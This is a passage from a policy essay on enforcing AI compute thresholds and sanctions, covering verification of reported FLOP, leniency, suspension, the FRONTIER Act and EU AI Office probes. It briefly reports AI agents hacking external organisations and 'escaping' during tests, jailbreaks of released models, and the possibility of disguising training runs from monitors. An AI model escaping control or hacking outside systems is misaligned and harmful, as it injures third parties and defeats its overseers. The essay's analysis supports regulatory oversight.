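None of these companies broke a reporting rule by merging below the threshold. The ban on anticompetitive mergers had not changed, but companies behaved as if it had become weaker. The agencies had learned about most mergers from the companies themselves, so Becker's p, the probability of being caught, fell when the duty to notify disappeared. A government that raises an AI reporting threshold should expect to lose information in the same way, even if its general safety laws still cover the exempt developers.

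Stapp accepts that the change increased merger activity but objects that the study does not show harm. Its industry categories are far broader than the markets in which companies compete, and some of the extra mergers may have been harmless deals that the cost of notification had discouraged. Blocked mergers fell from 13 a year before the change to 9 a year after it, but these numbers are too small to show whether enforcement outcomes had changed. A newer study, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, associates the change with a shift towards mergers within the same industry. It also finds a shift towards larger deals, which an exemption for small deals does not obviously explain.

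Wollmann's later study of kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers part of the objection. Patients need treatment several times a week and use nearby clinics, so a small merger can leave a town with a single provider. Wollmann examined about 4,000 changes in clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of which were exempt from notification. Exemption reduced the likelihood of enforcement by about 90%. After exempt deals that greatly reduced local competition, patient survival fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86%.

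Wollmann estimates that requiring notification of every dialysis merger would have produced $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. These figures come from a model of one industry and leave out the companies' own compliance costs, which would have to exceed about $2.1 billion to outweigh the estimated benefits.

### Deals just below the threshold

Some companies seem to have priced mergers to avoid having to report them. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, analysed 19,886 American deals announced between 2001 and early 2020. They sorted the deals into $2.5 million bands by distance from the notification threshold, and estimated how many to expect in each band from the number in the bands on either side.

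| Band | Expected deals | Actual deals |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 121 | 176 |
| Just above the threshold | 141 | 96 |

Companies often agree on round prices, which could produce a cluster by accident. Wollmann counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but also 200 at $45 million and 142 at $55 million. Round prices are less likely to explain the clustering in later years, because the threshold has changed annually since 2005 and is rarely a round number. Kepler and colleagues also repeated their test at 50 false thresholds, and only one produced a stronger result than the real one. Companies buying rivals had the most to fear from a review, and the clustering came largely from their deals. However, Wollmann found no clustering in dialysis, and the law forbids companies from manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification.

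The cluster is also small, at 55 extra deals in 19 years, while Wollmann attributes 324 extra mergers a year to the higher threshold. The two studies use different samples, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the level of a threshold matters more than manipulation near it.

### Checks on a known schedule

A regulator that checks at predictable times may also be misled. Under the Clean Air Act, many American monitoring sites measure air quality only once every six days, on dates published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days. The data covered 13 years, according to *Study: Polluters sometimes game system to avoid penalties* (Murez, 2021).

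Air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The difference came from brief reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city risked breaching the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, so local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions. The counties with the largest gaps tended to have wood product manufacturing or mining, according to the American Economic Association.

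Some monitors also seem to stop working when their readings would be most damaging. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) found one that took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. The paper also tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

Hiring outside monitors does not necessarily solve the problem. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) studied private firms that ran pollution monitoring stations in Chinese cities. After a reform, these firms became more likely to win other contracts from the governments of the cities they monitored. After a firm won such a contract, the fine-particle pollution it reported fell by 6%, while satellite measurements did not change. The assessors required by the FRONTIER Act would have a similar conflict of interest, because the developers they assess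 would hire them.

For compute, an annual inspection on a fixed date would be a poor check on what a developer did during the rest of the year. Continuous chip logs would be better.

### Checking a compute figure

AI regulators have no equivalent of the satellite data. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU's compute rules and those in the revoked US executive order relied on figures reported by developers. As of April 2026, no government in the survey had an independent technical way to verify those figures.

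The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted in July, lets the Commission require access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure when evaluating it. The access can match what the provider's own employees have. This could help the Commission investigate a suspicious figure, but it is not a routine check on every training run.

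Erben and colleagues discuss both notification and verification in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Their proposals do not represent the Commission's position. Like the Commission, they would have a developer notify before the main training run, when it commits resources to the run. They say the rules need to clarify when a developer is reasonably certain that it will cross the threshold. For example, a developer that budgets for 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, with an option to extend the run by 10%, could argue that it does not yet know whether it will pass 10^25.

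They suggest verifying a declared figure by comparing the two ways of calculating it. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, based on a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, but its records show that 10,000 H100 chips ran for 60 days. At full speed, those chips could have performed about 5.1 × 10^25 operations, so the declared figure implies the developer used less than 18% of their capacity. At 50% utilisation, the total would have been about 2.6 × 10^25, well over the EU threshold.

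There could be an innocent explanation, such as the chips having spent weeks on failed experiments, which the EU total excludes. But the developer would have to show what the chips were doing, and it is harder to invent two consistent sets of records than one number.

This comparison works only for runs the regulator knows about. Erben and colleagues discuss monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers as ways to find undeclared runs. A developer might also stay below a threshold by changing how it organises or counts its training, so the regulator has to check which training the developer's figure covers as well as the arithmetic.

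Ansari rates how ready the technical tools are. Cloud companies already keep billing records of chips and hours, but these don't cover developers that own their data centres or show a customer's total across several providers. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to disguise a training run. Power meters can detect a large cluster but not what it is computing. Meters built into the chips would be more precise, but would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread.

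With limited staff, a regulator should concentrate on developers that report nothing or report a figure just below the threshold. Kaplow and Shavell reach a similar conclusion in a version of their model with offences of different severity. The best policy is to examine most often those who report no offence, and never to examine those who admit to the worst one, because they have no worse offence to conceal. An AI regulator would still need to examine the largest models for safety reasons, but it has less reason to doubt that they are over the threshold.

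### How long the Commission can wait

A low chance of discovery in any one year matters less if the regulator can still impose a fine many years later. Under the July regulation, the European Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to fine a provider. If the conduct continues or recurs, the five years begin only when it stops. A provider that never notifies the Commission probably can't escape a fine by waiting, because its failure to notify continues.

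Any step the Commission takes to investigate the conduct, such as requesting documents or opening proceedings, restarts the five-year period. The total cannot exceed ten years, plus any time the Commission's decision is before the EU's Court of Justice.

Suppose a provider should have notified in March 2027 but does so only in March 2029. The Commission has until March 2034 to fine it. If the Commission requests documents in March 2033, the five years restart and the deadline becomes March 2038. A second request in 2037 would restart them again, but the outer limit for imposing a fine is March 2039. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to enforce it, and attempts to collect it restart that period too.

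These limits are long enough that missing evidence may be a bigger obstacle than an expired deadline. If a developer deletes its chip logs after a year, an investigator in 2034 will have little to check, so a law with a ten-year outer limit should also require developers to keep records for about ten years.

It is less clear how the rules apply to a false answer. A failure to notify lasts until the provider corrects it, but a misleading reply to a request could be a single act. If so, the five years would start when the provider sent the reply, even if the Commission discovered the error much later.

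### When an honest estimate is wrong

A heavy penalty for not reporting can punish developers who did not break the rule. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, everyone who breaks the rule reports it if the penalties are set correctly. If examiners sometimes make mistakes, the only people punished for not reporting are then innocent people wrongly judged guilty. In practice, not all developers who break the rule will report it, but a regulator that assumes every developer who doesn't report is dishonest will sometimes punish an honest one.

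The EU reduces this risk with its 30% margin for estimates and its requirement that a breach be intentional or negligent. A regulator could also check what the developer recorded before training began. An estimate with a dated calculation, stated assumptions and a range of uncertainty deserves more trust than one the developer reconstructs after an inquiry starts. If the true figure turns out to exceed the threshold, the regulator could penalize only the days of delay after the developer learned of the error, or should have learned of it.

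A developer's past estimates are useful evidence too. If its errors were random and equally likely to be too high or too low, five underestimates in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. Such a run could come from a faulty method rather than dishonesty, but either would justify requiring the developer to change its method.

The regulator could also let any developer whose range of estimates reaches the threshold send a provisional notice, with no further duties until the estimate is firmer. The notice would take almost no effort, so even a small penalty for not sending it would make it worth sending, and the regulator would learn which runs to watch.

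### Leniency for late reports

Daily fines encourage a developer to report on time, but once it is late, they can discourage it from reporting at all. Suppose the developer in the running example has been silent for 200 days, at $1 million a day. If it reports now, it pays $200 million in fines and $60 million for the duties, or $260 million in total. Suppose also that if it stays silent, there is a 50% chance that the regulator finds out at the end of the first year and no chance afterwards. The expected cost of silence is then half of $425 million, or $212.5 million, so the developer stays silent. Reporting would have been cheaper only during the first 152 days.

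A discount for voluntary reports can correct this. Kaplow and Shavell's formula sets the discount at 1 − p, where p is the chance of discovery, so a 50% chance halves the fine. Reporting on day 200 then costs $160 million, and reporting remains cheaper than silence until day 305. It does not stay cheaper for the whole year because it also makes the $60 million of duties certain.

The discount creates a different problem when developers delay deliberately. A developer that plans to confess later would pay only $500,000 for each day it doesn't report. If its model earns $1.85 million a day, as in the earlier example, delay is profitable even at the full fine, and the discount makes it more so. A regulator could avoid rewarding delay by first taking back whatever the developer gained from it and applying the discount only to the rest of the penalty. Developers that report promptly after finding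 an honest mistake would have little gain to return.

The discount should also depend on timing. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the discount should be large when investigators have little evidence and small once they have a strong case. A developer that reports before anyone asks saves the regulator the work of finding the breach, and an early report of a dangerous incident may also let others limit the harm. A developer that confesses after receiving a subpoena provides much less benefit.

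American law already penalises failure to report separately in some areas. Kaplow and Shavell note that companies can be fined for not reporting a release of hazardous substances, on top of any penalty for the release itself, and that federal sentencing guidelines treat organisations more harshly if they do not report their offences. But they also found that discounts for reporting were often modest, even where discovery was far from certain. The EU's July regulation contains no discount for voluntary reports. The Commission could still impose a lower fine on a provider that reported itself, but the provider would have to decide whether to report without knowing how much it would save.

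## Suspension and revocation as the last step

Every penalty described so far costs a developer money, and a rich developer may decide to pay. A regulator can also stop the activity, temporarily by suspension or permanently by revocation. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should keep such measures as the last in a series of steps, and that having them in reserve makes the earlier steps work.

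### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite drew the series as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warnings, fines, suspension and, at the tip, revocation. The regulator starts at the base, moves up a step only when the firm fails to respond, and moves back down if the firm starts to comply. The layers narrow towards the top because most cases should end in persuasion and very few in revocation.

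One reason to start gently is that many firms will comply when asked, and an early fine can turn a cooperative firm into one that fights every request. Persuasion also takes few resources, but it works on an unwilling firm only if the firm expects something worse to follow. A developer that expects nothing worse than a $500 million fine can ignore the warning and pay, but it may comply after the warning if it expects a suspension to follow the fine.

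The main objection is that a sanction is not credible if using it would do too much harm. Shutting down a frontier developer would cut off its customers and might give the market to a foreign rival, and both the developer and the government know this. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that a regulator with only drastic sanctions will rarely be able to use them, and they proposed adding milder sanctions that come first.

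Suppose revocation would cost a developer $10 billion, but the developer thinks there is only a 10% chance that the government would do it. The expected cost is then $1 billion. A one-year suspension that would cost $1 billion and has a 90% chance of happening has an expected cost of $900 million, so it deters nearly as much with a tenth of the disruption. Smaller steps also make the threat of revocation more believable, because a government that has tried everything else can defend revocation more easily. The two-week factory closure in the Surat trial was one such smaller step.

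Moving up the pyramid takes time, though. A training run may last only a few months, so a regulator that begins with persuasion could still be sending warnings when the run finishes. A law for frontier AI therefore also needs to let the regulator skip steps in an emergency.

### How long a suspension has to last

The developer in the running example earns $1,000 million a year from the 100 units it may lawfully use, and gains $2,000 million by using 200 more. It has a 50% chance of being caught and paying the flat $500 million fine. If the regulator also suspends all its operations for T years, the breach stops being profitable when

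0.5 × (500 + 1,000 × T) = 2,000

This gives T = 3.5 years. If the regulator carries out the suspension only half the time, because a court blocks it or the government relents, the developer counts only half of the lost income:

0.5 × (500 + 0.5 × 1,000 × T) = 2,000

The suspension then has to last seven years. Both figures treat future income as worth the same as income today. If the developer discounts future income by 10% a year, the shorter figure rises to a little over four years and the longer one to about 12.

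A suspension could be shorter if customers left for good. One year would be enough if the suspension also cost the developer $2.5 billion in later business. A ban that covers only one market would have to last longer. If a quarter of the developer's lawful income came from the EU, a ban there alone would have to last 14 years.

Regulators would find it hard to keep a leading developer closed for 3.5 years, so a suspension on top of a small fine has the same credibility problem as revocation. A larger fine shortens the suspension needed, to one year if the fine is $3 billion.

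### Eighteen days in June

The US government has already forced a frontier developer to take models offline, though not for breaking a compute rule. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

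The models had been out only a few days. The Commerce Department was worried about *jailbreaks*, ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and the government said a trusted partner had found one for Fable. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

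This weakens the claim that no government would dare to suspend a leading model, but it also suggests that such a suspension may be short. Eighteen days without lawful income would cost the developer in the running example about $49 million. Critics complained that even eighteen days gave Chinese competitors valuable time, and such pressure would grow if a suspension lasted years.

### The EU's steps

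The AI Act gives the European Commission a series of steps for dealing with providers of general-purpose models:

1. **Information request.** The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, demands documents by a deadline.
2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. **Required measures.** The Commission can require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" and make any commitments the provider offers binding.
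4. **Fine.** The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act or for obstructing the earlier steps.

Under the Act, unlike in the pyramid, withdrawal comes before the fine, even though a large provider would usually find withdrawal more painful. If a provider ignores an order to withdraw its model, the main penalty is the same fine of up to 3% of turnover, so enforcing withdrawal partly depends on the fine.

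The European Commission's July procedural regulation gives a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. It also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent and involve a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. The clause sets no expiry date for the measures.

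This system lets the Commission match its response to the breach and lets a provider defend itself before it pays. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, so the threat of sanctions remains after a settlement. But a provider could release and profit from several models while the ordinary steps are under way, and interim measures address this only when the danger is serious.

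### What the Commission has done so far

According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent its first two sets of formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after enforcement began. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked external organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reported that each company received two information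 requests and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies. As of 5 December, the Commission had announced no proceedings, restrictions or fines.

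The companies may argue that the Act does not apply because the incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts some research carried out before a model reaches the market. A Commission official answered that the rules do not cover the test phase but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts reject both of these grounds for applying the Act, the Commission could be unable to act against a model until its release, when it is hardest to stop.

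The pyramid is supposed to start with questions, so four months without a sanction is little evidence of weakness. But the AI Office has few people for the later steps. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

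The Commission also has to consider the American response. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price." After that warning, a developer could reasonably think the EU is less likely to withdraw an American model.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an *imminent catastrophic risk*. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a model that escapes control, or harmful conduct, such as a cyberattack, without meaningful human oversight.

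The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within the first ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

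A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but only with a new finding each time, and would have to lift it as soon as the risk had passed. Courts could review final orders but not provisional ones, except on constitutional grounds.

The orders would bind affiliates and successors, so a developer couldn't evade them by moving the model to a new subsidiary. They would also cover modified versions of the model, and new models trained largely on its outputs after the order. A smaller model that the developer had already trained would be exempt unless the Secretary named it.

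The U.S. House text sets a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an order. The developer in the running example earns about $8.2 million a day when it uses all 300 units, so the maximum would deter it if it were certain to pay, but not if it had only a 50% chance of paying. $10 million is about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue at its third-quarter rate. Prison is the stronger threat, since anyone who wilfully breaks an order could face up to ten years. The Attorney General could also get an injunction without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

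These powers are meant to stop a danger and would do little to punish a past breach. A provisional order followed by one final order would last up to 135 days and cost the developer in the running example about $370 million in lawful income. Extending the orders to 3.5 years would take 13 renewals, each requiring a new finding that catastrophe was imminent. A developer that files false reports about a safe model would never face an emergency order.

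The argument for this design is that the Secretary could act quickly, stopping a model first and justifying the decision afterwards. A partial order could also block one dangerous use while leaving others running. But one politician could shut a company down for more than a month before any court looked at the evidence. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, as calling the shutdown power one of the easiest provisions for a president to abuse against a disliked company.

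The bill contains some protection against this. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the bill's procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A government determined to act could still try to cite a different reason, such as the export of sensitive technology.

### Asking a court first

In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework that asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases, as Quartz (2026) reported. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., before it could suspend a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

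The draft's damage and casualty figures match those in the FRONTIER Act, but its list of causes is shorter. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model that escapes its developer's control. Anthropic's June framework had a fourth category, AI that speeds up AI development. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could not step in over AI-powered fraud or a model likely to kill only a few people.

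Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role. He said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and that courts can act quickly in an emergency, as they do over urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He also accepted that the bar for using the power must not be so high that nobody ever uses it.

Anthropic has its own reasons to worry about abuse. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February, before the June suspension, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in being hard to shut down, but the argument for involving a judge doesn't depend on its motives.

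Nathan Calvin of Encode objected to how much the government would have to prove. By Calvin's account, the department would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to its view. The judge would also have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin thought these requirements could make a suspension harder to obtain than it is under existing law.

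Anthropic's draft bill also appears to stop states from suspending models to prevent catastrophic harm. This matters because eight states suing OpenAI have asked courts to forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the wording on state powers.

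Thezvi argued that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should take a model down first and argue about it later. But he also noted in the same post that workplace safety law lets officials obtain a temporary court order without notifying the employer. A court could be fast enough if the law allowed such orders on preliminary evidence, so the heavy burden of proof seems to be a bigger problem than the need for a judge's approval.

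In the running example, deterring a developer that expects the judge to refuse half of all requests takes a seven-year suspension instead of a 3.5-year one. Requiring a judge's approval could instead allow shorter suspensions if it made an order more likely to stay in force. A minister's order can end with a phone call or a change of government, and a developer that knows this may spend the first weeks of a suspension lobbying.

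### Licences that a regulator can withdraw

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would require three kinds of licence. Developers would need one before training a model above 10^25 FLOP and another before building applications on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the application adds no significant capability. Data centres and cloud companies would need a compute licence above 10^17 FLOP per second.

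That last figure is the peak speed of only about 100 H100 chips, which would need more than six years at 50% utilisation to reach 10^25 FLOP. The licence would therefore cover many data centres that could not train a frontier model alone, but it would also make it harder to spread a large run across several small ones.

A licence shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, the government must show that a catastrophe is close, whereas ControlAI's scheme requires the developer to present a plan for reducing risks, including shutdown procedures, before training begins. A regulator could use such a licence to enforce a compute cap without waiting for evidence of danger. It could also enforce the cap through the data centre, whose owner has less to gain from a breach than the developer and would be hurt more by losing a licence.

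The proposal would forbid some behaviour regardless of size, including letting an AI escape its environment or improve other AI systems. If a developer broke these bans, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. A board could also order shutdowns, but the proposal mentions no fines or fixed-term suspensions.

The lack of intermediate penalties is a weakness. After the Hugging Face incident, a regulator with these powers would have had to choose between destroying much of a company's business and appearing to tolerate a breach. It might well have chosen to appear tolerant, and every other developer would have noticed. Fines and short suspensions would give the regulator penalties it could realistically impose.

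Opponents of licensing would add that it delays harmless models along with dangerous ones and favours companies that can afford the paperwork. A government could also abuse it by refusing licences to companies it disliked. Applying the rules only above a high compute threshold limits the number of companies affected, but the 10^25 threshold already covers tens of models, and the compute licence applies much more widely.

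### Spain, Portugal and the zero fine

EU budget rules are a good test of whether an automatic procedure makes a threat believable. They limit a government's annual deficit to 3% of GDP. In 2003 the member states' finance ministers suspended the enforcement procedure against France and Germany, which had both exceeded the limit. The EU tightened the rules in 2011 so that a fine proposed by the Commission against a euro country would take effect unless a large majority of governments voted against it.

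In July 2016 the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to correct their deficits. The rules allowed fines of up to 0.2% of GDP, roughly €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. The Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed in August. The reform had made it harder for governments to block a fine, but the Commission did not want one. Both countries were recovering from a severe crisis, and a fine would have increased the deficits it was meant to reduce.

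The threat may still have had some effect. After both countries received new deadlines, Portugal's deficit fell below 3% that year and Spain's did in 2018. Economic growth probably explains much of the improvement, so we can't tell from this case whether an unused sanction works. But the case suggests that removing one veto is not enough if the officials who start the procedure also find the penalty too painful.

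In 2015 the EU fined Spain €18.9 million for misreporting the deficit of the Valencia region, less than 1% of the fine it waived a year later. The 2015 fine was small enough to impose, and misreporting was easier to condemn than running a deficit in a recession. An AI regulator might similarly find it easier to punish a developer for a false compute report than to shut the developer down.

### Canada's exit from Kyoto

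Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, Canada promised to keep its average emissions in 2008 to 2012 at 6% below their 1990 level. A country that missed its target had to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. Canada was far above its target by 2011, and its environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost of complying at about C$14 billion.

Canada gave notice in December 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, and its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012. The five-year commitment period ended 16 days later, so Canada left before its shortfall fell due. The 30% surcharge made little difference because Canada could withdraw with one year's notice during that period.

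A treaty that caps compute would have the same weakness, and a multi-year average would make it worse by giving a government time to see a large debt coming. The treaty could require a notice period longer than the averaging period, or state that a country still owes any debt from before it left. Neither rule would force a government to comply. Other members would have to be able and willing to withhold something from it, such as advanced chips.

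A company that wants to keep operating in a country cannot easily escape its law. But it could pull out of that market, and the regulator might then struggle to collect a fine from abroad. A deposit paid in advance would reduce this risk.

### Models that are already public

Suspension works best on a model that runs only on computers its developer controls. The developer can switch off access within hours, as Anthropic did in June. If the developer has published the model's weights (its trained parameters), a regulator can order it to remove its own copy and can ask websites to remove theirs, but can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded and can keep running.

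An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind outsiders who know of it and act together with the developer. Someone who downloaded the weights a month before the order and works alone would probably not be bound. Stolen weights would also be hard to control this way, because thieves are unlikely to obey an order.

For open-weight models, a regulator therefore has to act before publication, either during training or in the short period between final tests and release. The EU's interim measures could block a release if the Commission knew about it in time and already had evidence of a breach. A training licence would give the regulator an earlier chance to stop the model. Suspending the developer after publication costs it money and may deter the next breach, but the model stays in use.
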